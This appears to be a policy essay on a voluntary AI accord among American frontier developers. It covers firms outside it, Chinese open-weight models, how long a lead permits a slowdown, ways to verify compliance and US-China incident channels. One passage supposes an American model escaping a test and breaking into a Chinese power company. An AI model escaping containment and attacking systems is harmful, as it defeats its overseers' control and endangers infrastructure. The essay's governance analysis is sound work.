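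Drafters can write a rule that takes effect only once enough developers have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect only after at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of those chemicals had ratified it. A limit on the pace of AI could likewise begin only when developers with two-thirds of the computing power used for frontier training had joined, so no developer would have to slow down first. If two-thirds of each member's competition then came from other members, the rule in the example would hold for any company with a d of at least 0.59.

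### American companies that did not sign

Microsoft and Amazon are the most prominent American companies outside the accord. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the chief executives agreed to the accord, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. In early December the signatories were still the original six.

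Both companies have already signed Europe's code of practice and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and Microsoft has agreed to government tests before release. Joining the accord would add little to these commitments, so the two companies should be the easiest outsiders to recruit.

The two companies' absence matters most for penalties, because both rent computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI. If members wanted cloud firms to suspend a careless developer's training runs, they would depend on two suppliers that had not committed to doing so.

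### Models that anyone can download

On December 1, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run on their own computers and change. Meta and Nvidia, which did sign the accord, also publish open-weight models, but the strongest come from China.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them or make users keep its safeguards. The House committees estimate that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

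Ordinary businesses use these models too, because they are cheap, adaptable and good enough. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything. American customers therefore have little financial leverage over the developers, and a ban by Congress would hurt the customers themselves.

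Some outsiders restrain themselves anyway. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, still well above its predecessor's 33. It is harder for users to restore missing knowledge than to remove a refusal, but a score of 81 percent suggests that most of the ability comes from general programming skill. Moonshot's decision is still useful evidence that a developer may limit its product's abilities without belonging to the accord.

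A norm for open-weight developers has to apply before they publish a model's weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published its weights 12 days later, on November 4. If developers waited 60 days instead and let outsiders test the model during that time, they could still repair a dangerous model or withhold its weights. Websites that host downloads and cloud firms that run open models for customers could also refuse any powerful model without a test report. Determined criminals would find a copy elsewhere, but most businesses would not look for one.

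### How much caution a lead can buy

The distance between members and outsiders limits how long members can slow down without being overtaken. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this distance for open-weight models by finding when a closed model first reached the score of today's best open one. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

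The measured gap between open models and the leading ones depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot train their models to pass. Amazon's results fit this pattern. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a public programming test, 78 percent to 71 percent. On very long tasks that Amazon keeps private, Kimi completed 13 percent and GPT-6 Astra completed 45 percent.

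If outsiders carry on as before, members can delay their work for extra caution by no more than the length of their lead. Suppose members have a lead of L days and slow to a fraction s of their old pace, while outsiders work at r times that old pace. The lead runs out after L/(r − s) days. If outsiders match the members' old pace (r = 1), a 93-day lead lets members stop for 93 days or work at half speed for 186, and either choice gives up 93 days of progress.

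Ninety-three days is a generous figure, because the measured gap grows every day until the next open model comes out. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and 52 when Moonshot first released the model. The table shows how long the lead would last if the gap were 93 days or 52.

| | Members stop | Members work at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 93-day lead, outsiders keep their pace | 93 days | 186 days |
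| 93-day lead, outsiders speed up by a quarter | 74 days | 124 days |
| 52-day lead, outsiders keep their pace | 52 days | 104 days |
| 52-day lead, outsiders speed up by a quarter | 42 days | 69 days |

Theft would shorten these times. If an outsider stole methods worth a month of progress, a 93-day lead would become 63 days. Raschka can compare only public models, so the actual lead could be longer or shorter. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, and their Chinese rivals may have some too.

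Amodei's proposed speed limit would use up the lead fairly slowly. If each wait of 60 to 90 days sets progress back by 20 to 30 days, as estimated earlier, a 93-day lead would cover three or four waits. It would cover almost 20 of the 14-day waits that Anthropic has adopted for itself, so competition from China is a poor argument against the shorter waits.

### Checking rivals who will not admit inspectors

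Embedded evaluators are unlikely to work across this divide. Moonshot has no reason to let an American evaluator in, and Anthropic would be unlikely to accept one from Beijing. But training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and both leave evidence outside the developer's premises.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concludes that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Engineers have yet to build many of these technologies or test them against someone determined to cheat.

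| Method | What it could show | Is it ready? | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of chip sales | How many advanced chips a country has bought | Partly | Smuggle chips or make its own |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Where the large data centres are, and roughly how big | Yes, for large sites | Spread the work over small sites |
| Chip location checks | Whether a chip is still where the buyer said it would be | Partly | Disconnect the chip |
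| Seals and cameras | Whether anyone has opened or rewired declared equipment | Yes, though AI sites would need their own designs | Use undeclared equipment |
| Declared training runs | Whether chips did the work their owner reported | No | Use undeclared chips |
| Chips that keep tamper-evident records | What kind of work each chip did | No | Break the chip's security |

Sales records alone are weak evidence of who has advanced AI chips. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 140,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, in about three weeks.

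Satellites make such a run harder to hide. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a single site would draw nearly 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. The owner could split the chips among 14 sites of 10,000, each resembling an ordinary data centre. But one of these sites alone would need more than nine months for the same run, and linking several over long distances is difficult. Governments can therefore already check for the largest secret training runs with some confidence, as long as the limit is high.

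A low limit requires far more intrusive checks. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, so smaller groups pose little danger. But universities and ordinary companies all over the world own larger groups, and inspectors would have to find them.

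Location checks use the speed of light. If a chip answers a signal from a known server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. Nvidia developed optional software for locating its chips in 2025. Governments could make such checks a condition of sale, but the checks would not show what the chip was doing.

Finding out what declared chips are doing is the hardest part. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the owner would have to provide training records that reproduce the saved fingerprints. If a secret run used 1 percent of a country's declared chips, a random sample of 300 chips would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time.

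Inspectors would then have to repeat part of the training on a computer that both governments trusted, without either government learning the other's secrets. No such computer exists, and chips do not always produce exactly the same result twice. For the next few years, a treaty could probably limit the size of training runs, but inspectors could not confirm that a Chinese developer had tested a model properly or waited 14 days before using it for research.

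### Bringing outsiders in

Access to markets is a strong incentive for companies that sell their models. Europe's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out and later helped poorer members pay to comply, and every country eventually joined. The chairmen of the two House committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. A ban would give Moonshot a reason to be more careful only if Moonshot could escape it by passing an independent test and cared about those customers.

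Advanced chips are a better bargaining tool with China, but Americans disagree about whether to bargain with them at all. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China on safety. A Reagan Foundation essay criticises the Trump administration for approving sales of chips that China's Huawei reportedly cannot yet match. Selling China more chips would probably raise r, the outsiders' pace, and shorten the members' lead. But the United States cannot bargain with chips it will never sell, and China's own chips are harder for foreigners to count. The United States could offer a limited number of chips in return for location checks and declared training runs, and stop selling if China broke the terms.

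Sharing safety tools costs less and requires less trust. Members could publish better ways to remove dangerous knowledge from training data, or to search a test environment for a route to the internet, and Moonshot could use them regardless of its government's view of Washington. Members would have to leave out methods that also make models more capable. These tools can help only developers that want to be careful, so they suit Moonshot better than a company that sees safety as a waste of time.

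Reciprocal limits offer the most benefit but are the hardest to agree on. The two sides can start with limits each would want anyway. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, although neither could verify that the other was complying. Both governments could next promise to require sealed environments for testing models' hacking abilities, and to warn each other if a model escaped.

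### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments took a small step in that direction during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House's fact sheet announced a dialogue on AI and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China's State Council confirmed both in almost the same words but used the term AI. The article also reported that the two governments planned their next exchange for November. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that economic officials had already discussed early warnings of AI threats.

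The channel doesn't verify anything, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American military. An early call could correct that mistake, if someone answered. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. As the title suggests, the two governments should make a habit of using the channel before a crisis. They could agree on what counts as an incident, set a 24-hour deadline for reporting one, and test the line every month.

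China's own proposals are broader. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a system centred on the United Nations, and describes China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The paper comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, and its contributors include people from Alibaba, Tencent and foreign universities. A UN system would give a voice to countries that bear the risks of AI without building it. However, almost all frontier developers are in the United States or China, so a deal between those two countries could cover most of the danger much sooner.

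In public, Beijing sounds more willing than Washington to accept limits on AI. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. But such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the leader to slow down.

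### Whether restraint hands rivals the lead

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would not. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants export controls to protect the lead that a slower pace would use up. The World Internet Conference's report argues that such controls have not stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. It also argues that treating AI as a contest makes other countries less willing to cooperate on safety. The smuggling figures give some support to the claim that controls have not stopped the spread, but a gap of three months or more suggests that something, possibly the controls, is still holding Chinese developers back.

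The House committees conclude that much of Chinese developers' progress depends on abilities extracted from American models, partly through fraudulent accounts. If they are right, an American slowdown would slow China too, because there would be fewer new models to copy. If members stopped and outsiders' pace fell to 60 percent of what it had been, a 93-day lead would last 155 days. The chairmen present copying as a reason to worry about China, but it also weakens the claim that restraint would quickly give China the lead.

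If Chinese developers could keep up their pace on their own, American companies that slowed down for a long time would eventually fall behind, and only a reciprocal limit could justify such a slowdown. A short slowdown is much easier to defend. Members with a lead of just 52 days could stop for 30 days to test a new model and still be about two weeks ahead, even if outsiders sped up by a quarter.
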